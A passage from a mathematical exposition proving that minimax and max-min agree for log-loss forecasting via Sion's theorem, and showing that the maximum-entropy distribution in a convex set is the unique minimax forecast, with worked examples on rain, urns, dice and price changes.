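The minimizer can keep the expected payoff to at most 3/7 by choosing ¼, ½ and 1 with probabilities 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7. He can't do better. If he puts probability at most 4/7 on y = 1, the reply x = 1 gives an expected payoff of at least 3/7. If he puts more than 4/7 on y = 1, then either x = 0 or some x slightly below ½ gives more than 3/7. The min-max is therefore 3/7, while the max-min is ⅓, so the game has no single value.

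The problem is that the payoff against y = 1 drops from 1 for numbers just below ½ to 0 at ½ itself. Under the usual notion of convergence for distributions, the randomized strategies form a compact set. But as a number approaches ½ from below, the strategy of always playing it converges to always playing ½, and the expected payoff drops in the limit, so it isn't upper semicontinuous. A stricter notion of convergence, such as convergence in total variation, makes the expected payoff continuous, but then the strategies no longer form a compact set.

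Restricting the players to a finite grid hides the problem, because every finite version of the game has a value by von Neumann's theorem. Aspect and Ewerhart found that, however fine the grid, the value is 2/5 when the grid divides the interval into an even number of steps (at least four) and 3/7 when the number is odd (at least five). For odd grids, slightly changing the payoff near its jumps gave values of 1/3, 2/5 and even 1/2, which is outside the range from 1/3 to 3/7.

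### An elementary proof

Simons records that mathematicians believed for some time that proving Sion's theorem required Brouwer's fixed-point theorem or a closely related result. Komiya's *Elementary Proof for Sion's Minimax Theorem* (1988) uses only compactness and the connectedness of a line segment, which means that two disjoint nonempty closed sets can't make up the whole segment. Komiya assumes that the minimizer's set is compact. For log-loss we want the maximizer's set Γ to be compact instead, and we get that version by reversing the sign of the payoff.

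Let f(P, q) be a loss that meets Sion's conditions, and let α be any number above the max-min. We need to find one forecast that loses less than α against every P in Γ, because the min-max is then below α. Since α can be as close to the max-min as we like, the min-max cannot exceed the max-min. We already know it cannot be smaller, so the two are equal.

First we reduce the problem to a finite list of forecasts. Let the bad set of a forecast q be all P in Γ against which q loses α or more. The loss is upper semicontinuous in P, so every bad set is closed. No P is in every bad set, because α is above the max-min and therefore for each P some forecast loses less than α. By compactness, there are finitely many forecasts whose bad sets have no P in common. So against every P, at least one of these forecasts loses less than α.

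Suppose the list has two forecasts, q₁ and q₂. The smaller of their losses is below α at every P, and by compactness and upper semicontinuity it attains a maximum over Γ. Choose β between that maximum and α. Let A be the set of P where the loss of q₁ is at least β, and B the set where the loss of q₂ is at least β. A and B are closed and disjoint.

Suppose, for contradiction, that every forecast on the segment from q₁ to q₂ has a nonempty bad set. For each q on the segment, we take the slightly larger set of all P where the loss of q is at least β. Quasi-convexity in q means that the loss of q is at most the larger of the losses of q₁ and q₂, so this set lies inside the union of A and B. Quasi-concavity in P makes the set convex and therefore connected, so it lies entirely in A or entirely in B. We colour q red if the set lies in A and blue if it lies in B. Then q₁ is red and q₂ is blue.

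The red forecasts form a closed set. Let a sequence of red forecasts converge to q, and let P be any member of the bad set of q. Since q loses at least α against P, and α is more than β, lower semicontinuity in q implies that forecasts far enough along the sequence also lose more than β against P. Those forecasts are red, so P is in A, and therefore q is red too. The same argument shows that the blue forecasts form a closed set. We have split a segment into two disjoint nonempty closed sets, which is impossible. So some forecast on the segment loses less than α against every P.

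The two coins show where the proof needs Γ to be convex. Suppose the forecasts are 0.3 and 0.7 and α is 0.5. Against each coin, one of these forecasts loses only 0.441. The forecast halfway between them, 0.5, loses more than α against both coins, but a set of two coins is not connected, so it can have one member in A and the other in B. When Γ contains all the mixtures, α = 0.5 is no longer above the max-min, because both original forecasts lose 0.780 against a fair coin and the forecast 0.5 loses 0.693 against every coin.

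For a list of three forecasts, we first consider the bad set of q₃, which is convex and compact. (If it is empty, q₃ is the forecast we want.) Against every P in that set, q₁ or q₂ has loss below α, so by the two-forecast argument some forecast between them has loss below α against every P in the set. Since q₃ has loss below α against the rest of Γ, this new forecast and q₃ form a list of two, and the same argument reduces that list to one. Longer lists shrink in the same way, which completes the proof.

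Computers have also checked the theorem. Mathlib, the shared library of mathematics for the proof checker Lean, contains a version that follows Komiya's proof. Meiburg (2025) describes a separate version in *Sion's Minimax*, a discussion among Lean users. Mathlib also includes a stronger form that guarantees a saddle point but requires both sets to be compact.

### Log-loss and forecasts of zero

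Let X have n outcomes, and let Γ be a nonempty, closed, convex set of distributions over them. Γ is compact because it is closed and probabilities are bounded. The expected log-loss L(P, q) is linear in P, and therefore quasi-concave in P. It is convex in q because −ln is convex, and therefore quasi-convex in q. It is also lower semicontinuous in q, because the loss rises continuously to infinity as q(x) approaches zero.

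The remaining condition, upper semicontinuity in P, fails. If a forecaster says that heads is certain, the expected loss is zero when the coin always lands heads, but infinite when tails has even a one-in-a-million chance. The loss therefore drops at the single point where P makes heads certain, which an upper semicontinuous function can't do. Sion's theorem also requires f to be real-valued, so it doesn't allow infinite losses. The simplest minimax theorem in Grünwald and Dawid, for finitely many outcomes, doesn't help because it assumes a bounded loss.

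The repair is to allow only forecasts that give every outcome a positive probability. The loss is then always finite, and it is continuous in both P and q. These forecasts form a convex set that isn't compact, because it lacks its boundary, but Sion's theorem needs only one compact set and Γ is compact. So, with q restricted to positive forecasts,

max over P in Γ of inf over q of L(P, q) = inf over q of max over P in Γ of L(P, q).

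It remains to show that the restriction changes neither value. Take any forecast q, with or without zeros, and mix in a little of the uniform distribution:

q′(x) = (1 − ε) q(x) + ε/n, with ε between 0 and 1.

Every outcome now has a positive probability, and q′(x) is at least (1 − ε) q(x). Taking logarithms and averaging over P gives

L(P, q′) ≤ L(P, q) − ln(1 − ε) for every P.

With ε = 0.01, the extra loss is at most about 0.01, and it shrinks to zero as ε does. The forecaster who was certain of heads now gives heads a probability of 0.995. The expected loss is then about 0.005, whether the coin always lands heads or has a one-in-a-million chance of tails.

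The bound holds for each P separately, so positive forecasts can come as close as we like to the entropy H(P). It is also the same for every P, so they can come equally close to the lowest worst-case loss that any forecast achieves. Both sides of the equation therefore keep their values when we allow zeros again, and

max over P in Γ of H(P) = inf over all q of max over P in Γ of L(P, q).

Other proofs use similar repairs. *Tight Bounds on Minimax Regret under Logarithmic Loss via Self-Concordance* (2020) considers a sequence of yes-or-no forecasts and keeps each one between δ and 1 − δ. This also makes the forecaster's set compact, and it raises the loss by at most 2δ per forecast, which vanishes as δ goes to zero. For a problem about testing hypotheses by betting, *An iterated-logarithm price of anytime validity for log-optimal e-processes* (2026) describes an argument that mixes a small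 constant into the gambler's capital. With finitely many outcomes, this makes the logarithm continuous, so Sion's theorem applies.

The result is that the min-max equals the max-min and that some distribution in Γ achieves the highest entropy. The second part relies on Γ being compact. The greatest lower bound of upper semicontinuous functions is upper semicontinuous, and such a function reaches its maximum on a compact set. *Von Neumann–Sion minimax theorem* (Delatte, 2022) gives the mirror image of this argument, in which the minimizer's set is compact.

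The set of positive forecasts may not contain a minimax forecast. If every distribution in Γ rules out snow, for example, the best forecast gives snow zero probability, so it is not in the set. Once we allow zeros again, a minimax forecast exists, because the set of all forecasts is compact and the worst-case loss is lower semicontinuous in q. Sion's theorem does not identify this forecast, so we need a separate argument, which for log-loss uses strict propriety. *Pooling Sequential Evidence Across Hypotheses* (2026) divides a proof about combining statistical tests in the same way, using Sion's theorem to show that the values are equal and a condition on derivatives to identify the optimal strategy.

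## Why does the best worst-case forecast equal a worst-case distribution?

When Γ is closed and convex and there are finitely many outcomes, the lowest worst-case loss that forecasts can approach is the highest entropy in Γ. Exchanging the minimum and maximum gives this number, but not the forecast that achieves it. Under log-loss, that forecast is always the worst-case distribution itself, as in the rain example, where both were 0.6.

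We write W(q) for the worst-case loss of a forecast q, which is the highest value of L(P, q) over all P in Γ.

### The proof, line by line

Let P\* be a member of Γ with the highest entropy, and suppose for now that some forecast q\* is minimax.

1. W(q\*) = H(P\*), because the min-max equals the max-min. This line uses the exchange.
2. H(P\*) ≤ L(P\*, q\*), because entropy is the lowest expected loss against P\*.
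3. L(P\*, q\*) ≤ W(q\*), because P\* belongs to Γ.
4. By line 1, the two ends of this chain are equal, so L(P\*, q\*) = H(P\*). The forecast q\* is therefore a best reply to P\*.
5. The only best reply to P\* is P\*, so q\* = P\*. This line uses strict propriety.

Lines 2 and 3 hold for any loss and any Γ. The two bent coins, with 10% and 90% chances of heads, show why we need line 1. In that example, log-loss is still strictly proper, but the min-max is higher than the max-min, and the minimax forecast of 0.5 is not a best reply to either coin.

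The same lines show that (P\*, q\*) is a saddle point. No P in Γ gives q\* a loss above W(q\*), which equals L(P\*, q\*), and no forecast has a loss below H(P\*) against P\*.

Grünwald and Dawid argue in the opposite direction, starting from a saddle point (P\*, q\*) under any loss (Theorem 4.1). The forecaster cannot gain by changing q\* alone, so q\* is a best reply to P\* and L(P\*, q\*) = H(P\*). Nature cannot gain by changing P\* alone, so every P in Γ has H(P) ≤ L(P, q\*) ≤ H(P\*), and P\* has the highest entropy. Therefore W(q\*) = H(P\*), while any other forecast q has W(q) ≥ L(P\*, q) ≥ H(P\*), so q\* is minimax. If the loss is also strictly proper, every saddle point has the form (P\*, P\*) (Corollary 4.2). This applies to the Brier score as well as to log-loss, but each rule has its own entropy, so different rules can have different worst-case distributions.

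For Shannon entropy the result is older. Topsøe (1979), in *Information Theoretical Optimization Techniques*, described a game in which nature picks a distribution, an observer picks a code, and the observer's loss is the average code length. He proved that the observer has exactly one optimal code. If a distribution of highest entropy exists, the lengths of the optimal code match it. Topsøe (2014), in *A Quantitative Theory of Cognition with Applications*, credits Pfaffelhuber with finding the connection independently and extends it to strictly proper losses in an abstract setting without probabilities. *The Maximum von Neumann Entropy Principle* (2026) has a version for quantum states, which assumes that the loss is finite and continuous. Log-loss doesn't meet this condition if forecasts may contain zeros.

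### Why the minimax forecast exists

The proof above assumed that a minimax forecast exists. To remove this assumption, take a sequence of forecasts q₁, q₂, … whose worst-case losses tend to H(P\*). The exchange guarantees that there is one. Since P\* belongs to Γ,

H(P\*) + KL(P\*‖qₙ) = L(P\*, qₙ) ≤ W(qₙ).

The divergence KL(P\*‖qₙ) is therefore at most W(qₙ) − H(P\*), which tends to zero. By Pinsker's inequality, the forecasts qₙ converge to P\*.

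Now fix any P in Γ. Each qₙ loses at most W(qₙ) against P. Because the loss is lower semicontinuous in the forecast, it can't jump up in the limit, so

L(P, P\*) ≤ H(P\*).

This holds for every P in Γ, so W(P\*) is at most H(P\*). No forecast has a worst-case loss below H(P\*), so P\* is minimax.

The argument also shows that P\* is unique, because it applies to any distribution with the highest entropy, and one sequence of forecasts cannot converge to two different limits. The minimax forecast is unique too, because any forecast q with W(q) = H(P\*) must have KL(P\*‖q) = 0, so q = P\*. The minimax forecast therefore belongs to Γ, even though we also allowed forecasts outside Γ.

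P\* also gives a positive probability to every outcome that is possible under some P in Γ. Otherwise L(P, P\*) would be infinite for that P, but we have just shown that it is at most H(P\*). So a forecaster who uses P\* never incurs the infinite penalty if the true distribution is in Γ.

If Γ is not closed, it may not contain a worst-case distribution. Suppose the chance of rain is strictly above 0.6 and at most 0.9. The minimax forecast is still 0.6, but that distribution is no longer in Γ, and every member of Γ has lower entropy than some other member.

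### A proof without a minimax theorem

For log-loss we can also prove that a saddle point exists without using Sion's theorem. Topsøe's 1979 paper and Grünwald and Dawid's appendix both contain more general versions of the argument. Take any P in Γ and mix a little of it into P\*:

P′ = (1 − λ)P\* + λP, with λ between 0 and 1.

Γ is convex, so P′ is in Γ and its entropy is at most H(P\*). We can also write this entropy as the loss of the forecast P′ under P′, which is an average of its losses under P\* and P:

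H(P′) = (1 − λ)L(P\*, P′) + λL(P, P′) ≥ (1 − λ)H(P\*) + λL(P, P′).

Since H(P′) ≤ H(P\*), we have L(P, P′) ≤ H(P\*). As λ goes to zero, P′ tends to P\*, so lower semicontinuity gives L(P, P\*) ≤ H(P\*). This inequality is nature's half of the saddle-point condition, and the forecaster's half follows from propriety. The saddle point implies that the min-max equals the max-min.

In the rain example, the saddle point is (0.6, 0.6). The forecast 0.6 has its highest expected loss when the chance of rain is 0.6, and any other forecast has a higher expected loss at that chance. When the forecaster knows only a range for the probability of a yes-or-no event, P\* is the point in the range closest to 0.5. A range from 0.3 to 0.9 would give a forecast of 0.5.

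### How close must a good forecast be to P\*?

Exact solutions are rare in practice, so it helps to know how far a nearly minimax forecast can be from P\*. For every forecast q,

W(q) ≥ H(P\*) + KL(P\*‖q),

again because P\* is in Γ. Topsøe used this bound in 1979 to prove that the optimal code is unique. If the worst-case loss of q is within ε of the minimum, then KL(P\*‖q) ≤ ε, and by Pinsker's inequality q and P\* differ by at most √(ε/2) on the probability of any event.

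The converse fails, since a forecast can be fairly close to P\* and still have a much higher worst-case loss. In the rain example, a forecast of 0.4 has a divergence of only 0.081 from P\*, but its worst-case loss is 0.203 above the minimum because that loss occurs when the chance of rain is 0.9, not 0.6.

A second bound limits how far another member of Γ can be from P\*. Because L(P, P\*) is H(P) + KL(P‖P\*), the inequality L(P, P\*) ≤ H(P\*) becomes

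H(P\*) − H(P) ≥ KL(P‖P\*) for every P in Γ.

So any distribution in Γ with nearly maximal entropy must be close to P\*. For a 90% chance of rain, the entropy is 0.348 below the maximum, and the divergence from P\* is 0.226.

Topsøe's 2014 paper combines the two bounds. For every P in Γ and every forecast q,

H(P) + KL(P‖P\*) + KL(P\*‖q) ≤ W(q).

This is useful when we have a candidate P in Γ but don't know P\*. If we also use P as the forecast, W(P) − H(P) is at least the sum of the two divergences between P and P\*. By Pinsker's inequality, this sum is at least 4 · TV². Suppose a search of the rain range has reached 0.65. Its worst-case loss is 0.678 and its entropy is 0.647, a gap of 0.031. The chance of rain under P\* must then be within 0.088 of 0.65. The actual difference is 0.05, but we can compute the bound without knowing P\*.

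### The Pythagorean inequality

The second bound has a geometric form. Let U be the uniform distribution over the n outcomes. Since KL(P‖U) = ln n − H(P), the distribution with the highest entropy is the one with the smallest divergence from U, and the bound becomes

KL(P‖P\*) + KL(P\*‖U) ≤ KL(P‖U) for every P in Γ.

Under the Brier score, these divergences are squared distances, so the inequality means that the triangle formed by P, P\* and U has an angle of at least 90 degrees at P\*. P\* is then the closest point in Γ to U. For log-loss and a 90% chance of rain, the left side of the inequality is 0.226 + 0.020 = 0.246, and the right side is 0.368.

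Grünwald and Dawid's Theorem 10.1 shows that this inequality is equivalent to a saddle point. When the reference is U, the proof takes one step, because writing the divergences from U in terms of entropies turns the inequality back into L(P, P\*) ≤ H(P\*). The theorem also allows a reference distribution P₀ other than U. The score in that game is the forecaster's loss minus P₀'s loss, and P\* is the member of Γ with the smallest divergence from P₀. For U, this difference is the ordinary loss minus the constant ln n, so the game is essentially the original one.

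The equivalence does not require Γ to be convex, so we can use it to check whether a particular non-convex set has a saddle point. Suppose the only possible chances of rain are 0.6 and 0.9. The calculation above still applies, so (0.6, 0.6) is a saddle point. If the chances are instead 0.1 and 0.9, both members have the same entropy, and we can take P\* to be 0.9. But KL(P‖P\*) for the other member is 1.758, already far above the 0.368 on the right side. So there is no saddle point, which agrees with the gap we found for the bent coins. Grünwald and Dawid give a similar example for the Brier score, with a Γ whose distributions form the surface of a sphere. The closest point to U is minimax if U lies outside the sphere, but not if U lies inside it.

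### Which distributions are worst against P\*?

P\* is a worst-case distribution in two senses. It is the only member of Γ that maximizes H(P), the loss of the best forecast against P. It also maximizes L(P, P\*), the loss of forecasting P\*, but other members of Γ may give that forecast the same loss.

In the urn with thirty red marbles and sixty that are blue or yellow, P\* gives each colour a probability of ⅓. This forecast loses ln 3, or 1.099, whichever marble is drawn, so its expected loss is 1.099 under every distribution in Γ. One of those distributions describes an urn with no blue marbles, and a forecaster who knew it was the true one could reduce the expected loss to its entropy, 0.637. *Maximum Entropy and the Glasses You are Looking Through* (Grünwald, 2000) shows that when Γ consists of all distributions with given averages, P\* always has the same expected loss under each of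 them, which makes it an equalizer forecast.

In the rain example, P\* is at the edge of Γ, and it is the only distribution in Γ that maximizes the expected loss of the forecast P\*. But the minimax result by itself does not imply that the true distribution is P\*, or even that a hostile opponent would choose P\* once the forecaster has announced it.

When we combine several experts' forecasts, the improvement over their average log-loss can also be equal across outcomes. Suppose one expert gives rain a probability of 0.9 and another 0.6, and we want the largest guaranteed improvement. For each outcome, we take the geometric mean of the two probabilities, which is 0.735 for rain and 0.2 for no rain, and then rescale the two means to add up to 1. This gives rain a probability of 0.786, and the loss is 0.067 below the experts' average whether or not it rains. Any forecast with a larger guaranteed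 improvement would have a lower loss than this one in both cases. It would then have a lower expected loss even when the chance of rain is 0.786, which contradicts propriety. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) proves this kind of result for other proper rules, each with its own way of averaging, and relates it to Grünwald and Dawid's theorem.

### What goes wrong without strict propriety

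Zero-one loss is proper but not strictly proper. Suppose a guesser must name how a coin will land and knows nothing about the coin, so Γ contains every chance of heads from 0 to 1. The fair coin has the highest entropy, ½. Against it, the guesser's expected loss is ½ whatever he chooses, so every act is a best reply. But if he names heads with probability b, his worst-case loss is the larger of b and 1 − b, which is lowest only at b = ½. Lines 1 to 4 of the proof still hold, but line 5 fails. As Grünwald and Dawid note, finding P\* does not help the guesser choose among the best replies.

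In this example the minimax act happens to have the same probabilities as P\*. Suppose a price will fall by 1, stay the same or rise by 1, and the forecaster knows only that the expected change is ½. If t is the probability of a fall, then the price stays the same with probability ½ − 2t and rises with probability ½ + t, where t ranges from 0 to ¼. A rise is always a most likely outcome, so the zero-one entropy is ½ − t. This is highest at t = 0, so P\* gives "same" and "rise" a probability of ½ each.

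The best replies to P\* are to name "same" with some probability a and "rise" otherwise. The expected loss of such an act is

½ + (3a − 1)t.

The worst-case loss is ½ whenever a is at most ⅓, and Grünwald and Dawid find that all of these acts are minimax. Copying P\* means setting a = ½, which raises the worst-case loss to 0.625. If we treat zero-one loss as a scoring rule in which outcomes tied for first place share the credit, forecasting the worst-case distribution P\* also has a worst-case loss of 0.625, while any forecast that ranks "rise" first loses at most ½.

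The mixing proof fails for zero-one loss at the step where we take the limit. Suppose P gives "fall" probability ¼ and "rise" probability ¾. Mixing even a tiny amount of P into P\* makes "rise" the single most likely outcome, so a forecast of that mixture has a loss of only ¼ under P. At P\* itself the outcomes are tied, and the loss under P jumps to 0.625. Zero-one loss is therefore not lower semicontinuous, as the limit step requires.

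### Losses that are not convex in the forecast

Sion's theorem requires the loss to be quasi-convex in the forecast, and log-loss meets this condition because it is convex. *Bayesimax Theory* (2025), which uses Sion's theorem to choose prior distributions, treats all strictly proper losses as convex, but some aren't.

Spherical loss is an example. Up to a constant, it is 1 − q(x)/‖q‖, where ‖q‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared forecast probabilities. It is strictly proper, as Buchweitz and colleagues note. The expected loss is lowest when q, as a vector, points in the same direction as P, and P is the only forecast that does. If it stays dry, forecasts of 0.8, 0.9 and 1 for rain have losses of 0.757, 0.890 and 1.000. The average of the first and last losses is 0.879, which is less than the 0.890 at the midpoint, so the loss is not convex.

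With two outcomes, a lack of convexity does no harm, because the expected loss of a smooth proper rule is still quasi-convex in the forecast q. *Bregman Divergence Bounds and Universality Properties of the Logarithmic Loss* (2018) gives its slope as w(q)(q − p), where p is the true chance and w(q) is the nonnegative weight that the rule gives to decisions with threshold q. The expected loss therefore never rises before q = p and never falls after it. Convexity is stricter, and *On the Universality of the Logistic Loss Function* (2018) shows that it requires w′(q)/w(q) to stay between −1/q and 1/(1 − q). Spherical loss fails this condition at q = 0.9, where the ratio is −2.93 and the lower limit is −1.11.

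With three outcomes, even quasi-convexity can fail. Consider

loss = 1/√q(x) + Σ √q(y), summing over all y in X.

This rule comes from applying the tangent-plane construction to the strictly concave entropy 2 Σ √p(x), so it is strictly proper. Its loss is not quasi-convex, because the loss at the midpoint between two forecasts can be higher than at either of them. If the first outcome happens, the forecasts (0.2, 0.8, 0) and (0.2, 0, 0.8) both have a loss of 3.578, but the forecast halfway between them, (0.2, 0.4, 0.4), has a loss of 3.948.

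The usual fix is to let the forecaster choose a forecast at random, for example by tossing a coin to decide between two of them. The expected loss is then linear in the probabilities of choosing each forecast, and so quasi-convex. Sion's theorem then lets us swap the minimum and maximum, provided we handle forecasts of zero as we did for log-loss, by mixing in a little of the uniform distribution.

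The forecaster doesn't have to randomize. Against P\*, the loss of a random forecast is an average of L(P\*, q) over the forecasts q it might produce. Each of these values is at least H(P\*), with equality only at q = P\*. The only best reply is therefore to announce P\* with certainty, and line 5 of the proof shows that this is also the minimax choice. The mixing proof reaches the same conclusion without randomizing, because it never uses quasi-convexity. It needs only a proper loss that is lower semicontinuous in the forecast, a convex Γ and a member of Γ with the highest entropy.

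## How is the worst-case distribution found when only averages are known?

P\* is the member of Γ with the highest entropy, and finding it generally takes a numerical search. The search is much simpler when the forecaster knows only the average of some quantity, such as the mean score of a loaded die. The solution then has a known form, and we can prove in a few lines that it is minimax.

Let t(x) be a number attached to each outcome x, and let Γ contain every distribution P with

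Σ p(x) t(x) = τ,

where the forecaster knows τ. A known probability is a special case. In the urn with thirty red marbles out of ninety, t(x) is 1 for red and 0 for the other colours, and τ is ⅓.

### Forecasts with equal losses

Suppose the loss of a forecast q has the form a − βt(x), for some constants a and β. Its expected value is then a − βτ under every member of Γ, so q is an equalizer forecast. For log-loss this means −ln q(x) = a − βt(x), or

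q(x) = exp(βt(x))/Z, with Z = Σ exp(βt(y)), summing over all y in X.

Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1, and a is ln Z.

No other kind of forecast has the same expected loss throughout Γ. Grünwald proved in 2000 that a function of the outcome has the same expected value throughout Γ only if it is a constant plus a multiple of t(x), at least on the outcomes that Γ allows. If a member P of Γ gives every outcome a positive probability, we can change its probabilities by small amounts v(x) with Σ v(x) = 0 and Σ v(x)t(x) = 0, and the result is still in Γ. The expected loss must then stay the same, so Σ v(x)·(−ln q(x)) = 0. By linear algebra, this holds for all such changes only if −ln q(x) is a constant plus a multiple of t(x).

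It remains to choose β so that q itself has average τ. As β increases, q moves probability towards outcomes with larger t(x). Its average rises continuously from the smallest value of t to the largest, with a slope equal to the variance of t under q. For any τ strictly between those extremes there is therefore exactly one suitable β, and we call the resulting forecast p\*. (If τ is itself the largest value, only outcomes with that value are possible, and p\* is uniform over them.)

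The forecasts for all values of β form an exponential family. If the forecaster knows several averages, the exponent becomes β₁t₁(x) + β₂t₂(x) + …, with one term for each. If we measure losses relative to those of a reference distribution P₀, the solution is proportional to p₀(x) exp(βt(x)). Bayesian updating produces distributions of this kind. *The concentration game* (2026) describes a posterior as the distribution with the smallest divergence from the prior among those with the same average score.

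### From equal losses to the optimum

Grünwald and Dawid use the equalizer property to prove that p\* is optimal for both players. For every P in Γ,

L(P, p\*) = ln Z − βτ.

Since p\* belongs to Γ, we can put P = p\*, which shows that this constant is H(p\*). Any other P in Γ has

H(P) < L(P, p\*) = H(p\*),

because P is the only best reply to itself. So p\* is the only member of Γ with the highest entropy. Any forecast q other than p\* has

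W(q) ≥ L(p\*, q) > H(p\*) = W(p\*),

so p\* is also the only minimax forecast. The proof does not need a minimax theorem or even a convex Γ.

Topsøe (2007), in *Exponential Families and MaxEnt Calculations for Entropy Measures of Statistical Physics*, calls the general version a robustness lemma. If an equalizer forecast belongs to Γ, it is the unique optimum for both players under any strictly proper loss. Topsøe even defines an exponential family as a set of equalizers, and remarks that it is odd to solve the problem without Lagrange multipliers, the standard method for maximizing under constraints. The lemma requires the forecast to belong to Γ. In the rain example, the forecast 0.5 is an equalizer, but it lies outside Γ and is not minimax.

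Equal losses also turn the earlier bound on the entropy of P into an equation: it is below the maximum by exactly KL(P‖P\*).

Grünwald also points out a practical benefit. A forecaster who believes p\* expects an average loss of H(p\*), and this will be the average loss even if p\* is wrong, as long as the true distribution is in Γ. The forecaster's other expectations may be wrong, except for those of quantities linear in t(x).

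### A price that rises by 0.75 on average

Suppose again that a price will change by −1, 0 or 1, but now the expected change is 0.75. Here t(x) = x. If the probability of a fall is s, the probability of no change must be 0.25 − 2s and that of a rise must be 0.75 + s, so s can be anything from 0 to 0.125.

Let r = exp(β). The probabilities of a fall, no change and a rise are proportional to 1/r, 1 and r, so the condition on the average is

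(r − 1/r)/(1/r + 1 + r) = 0.75.

This simplifies to r² − 3r − 7 = 0, whose positive solution is r = 4.541. So β is 1.513, Z is 5.762, and

p\* = (0.038, 0.174, 0.788).

The log-losses for the three outcomes are 3.264, 1.751 and 0.238. They fall by 1.513 at each step, as the linear form requires. The entropy is ln Z − 0.75β = 0.616.

We can check the equalizer property at the two ends of Γ. If the price never falls, the true distribution is (0, 0.25, 0.75), and the expected loss is

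0.25 × 1.751 + 0.75 × 0.238 = 0.616.

If it always moves, the true distribution is (0.125, 0, 0.875), and the expected loss is

0.125 × 3.264 + 0.875 × 0.238 = 0.616.

The entropies of these two distributions are only 0.562 and 0.377, so a forecaster who knew the true distribution could do better.

With more outcomes, the equation for β rarely has a neat solution. A standard example, which Edwin Jaynes often used to promote the much-disputed principle of maximizing entropy, is a die with an average score of 4.5 instead of 3.5. A numerical search gives the probabilities 0.054, 0.079, 0.114, 0.165, 0.240 and 0.347 for the scores 1 to 6, and each extra spot multiplies the probability by about 1.45. The expected loss of this forecast is 1.614. It would be the same if the die showed only fours and fives, equally often, although someone who knew this could reduce the loss to 0.693.

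### The same problem under the Brier score

The Brier score has a different worst case for the same Γ. Its loss is 1 − 2q(x) + Σ q(y)², so for the loss to be linear in t(x), the forecast itself must be linear in t(x). For outcomes −1, 0 and 1 with average τ, Grünwald and Dawid find that the only linear candidate is

q(x) = ⅓ + τx/2.

With τ = 0.5 this gives (0.083, 0.333, 0.583), while log-loss gives (0.116, 0.268, 0.616). Each forecast is an equalizer for its own loss. The formula works only if τ is between −⅔ and ⅔. With τ = 0.75, for example, the probability of a fall would be −0.042.

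To find the solution for τ = 0.75, we maximize the Brier entropy directly. In terms of s, it is

1 − s² − (0.25 − 2s)² − (0.75 + s)² = 0.375 − 0.5s − 6s².

This is highest at s = 0, so the worst-case distribution is (0, 0.25, 0.75). Γ is a line segment, and this endpoint is its closest point to the uniform distribution. Since the Brier score is strictly proper and continuous, (0, 0.25, 0.75) is also the minimax forecast.

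This forecast is not an equalizer, because its losses for the three outcomes (1.625, 1.125 and 0.125) do not fall in equal steps. Its expected loss is 0.375 − 0.5s, which is 0.375 if the price never falls and 0.3125 if the price always moves.

Under log-loss the same forecast has an infinite worst case, because it gives a fall zero probability and every member of Γ with s above 0 gives it a positive probability. By contrast, the log-loss solution (0.038, 0.174, 0.788) has a worst-case Brier loss of 0.384, only 0.009 above the minimum. The worst-case distribution therefore depends on the loss function as well as on Γ.

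### When the solution is at an edge

For log-loss with a known average strictly between the extremes, p\* gives every outcome a positive probability. We can therefore move a little from p\* towards any other member of Γ, or in the opposite direction, without leaving Γ. Grünwald and Dawid note that when the worst-case distribution is interior in this way, the minimax forecast is an equalizer, meaning that its expected loss is the same under every distribution in Γ. This expected loss changes at a constant rate along any line through p\*, so if it fell in one direction it would rise in the other. It cannot rise within Γ, because it is already at its maximum at p\*.

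At an edge of Γ, one of the two directions may be unavailable. This is what happened with the Brier score, and it also happens with log-loss if the forecaster knows only a bound on the average. Suppose the expected price change is at least 0.75. If its actual value is m, the forecast p\* from before has an expected loss of

1.751 − 1.513m.

This is highest at m = 0.75, so the worst-case loss is still 0.616, and p\* is still both the worst-case distribution and the minimax forecast. But p\* is no longer an equalizer, since its expected loss at m = 0.9 is only 0.389. The rain example works the same way, because the probability of rain is the average of a quantity that is 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't, so the solution there is at the lower bound of 0.6.

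A bound makes no difference if the uniform distribution satisfies it. If the forecaster knows only that the expected price change is at least −0.5, the best forecast is ⅓ for each outcome, which has a loss of 1.099 whatever happens.

If Γ consists of all mixtures of a finite list of distributions, then P\* is a mixture of some of them. Even when P\* is at the edge of Γ, forecasting it has the same expected loss under every distribution with positive weight in that mixture. The weighted average of these losses equals the maximum expected loss over Γ, so none of them can be below it. *Information Theory for Expectation Measures* (2025) applies this to finding one code for several data sets. The code that minimizes the longest average code length across the data sets comes from the mixture with the highest entropy. In the rain example, the listed distributions give rain probabilities of 0.6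 and 0.9, and all the weight is on 0.6.

### When the average comes from data

In practice a forecaster usually knows the average of a sample, not the expected value under an unknown distribution. *Entropy Concentration and the Empirical Coding Game* (Grünwald, 2008) studies a game for this situation. Nature chooses a sequence of n outcomes whose average is exactly τ. The forecaster predicts the outcomes one at a time, and the losses add up.

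If the forecaster knows n, the best strategy is to spread the probability evenly over all the sequences that satisfy the constraint. If there are N such sequences, the total loss is ln N. No strategy can guarantee less, because every strategy gives at least one of these sequences a probability of 1/N or lower. Applying the forecast p\* to each outcome separately gives a total loss of n·H(p\*) on each of these sequences, which is always higher than ln N because p\* also gives some probability to sequences that break the constraint.

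The table shows both losses for the price example, where an average of exactly 0.75 is possible only if n is a multiple of 4. The third column gives the frequencies of a fall, no change and a rise, averaged over all the allowed sequences.

| Length n | Allowed sequences | Average frequencies | Loss if n is known | Loss of p\* | Extra loss per outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 0, 0.250, 0.750 | 1.39 | 2.47 | 0.270 |
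| 8 | 36 | 0.028, 0.194, 0.778 | 3.58 | 4.93 | 0.168 |
| 100 | 4.5 × 10²⁵ | 0.037, 0.175, 0.787 | 59.07 | 61.63 | 0.026 |

The frequencies approach p\* as n grows, as a 1981 theorem by van Campenhout and Cover predicts. Grünwald shows that with k known averages, none of them redundant, the extra total loss of p\* is about (k/2) ln n plus a constant, so the extra loss per outcome tends to zero.

The even-spread strategy fails if the forecaster is wrong about n. Suppose he expects four price changes, but there are eight, and the price rises six times and then stays the same twice. The average over all eight is 0.75, as required. But the first four are all rises, with an average of 1, so the forecaster gave that sequence zero probability and his loss is infinite.

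When n is unknown, Grünwald proves that p\* minimizes the worst-case loss per outcome over all lengths and all sequences that satisfy the constraint. The theorem assumes that each t takes evenly spaced values, as it does here. The loss per outcome of p\* is H(p\*) on every such sequence. No forecast can guarantee less, because even when n is known, the lowest loss per outcome that a forecast can guarantee tends to H(p\*) as n grows.

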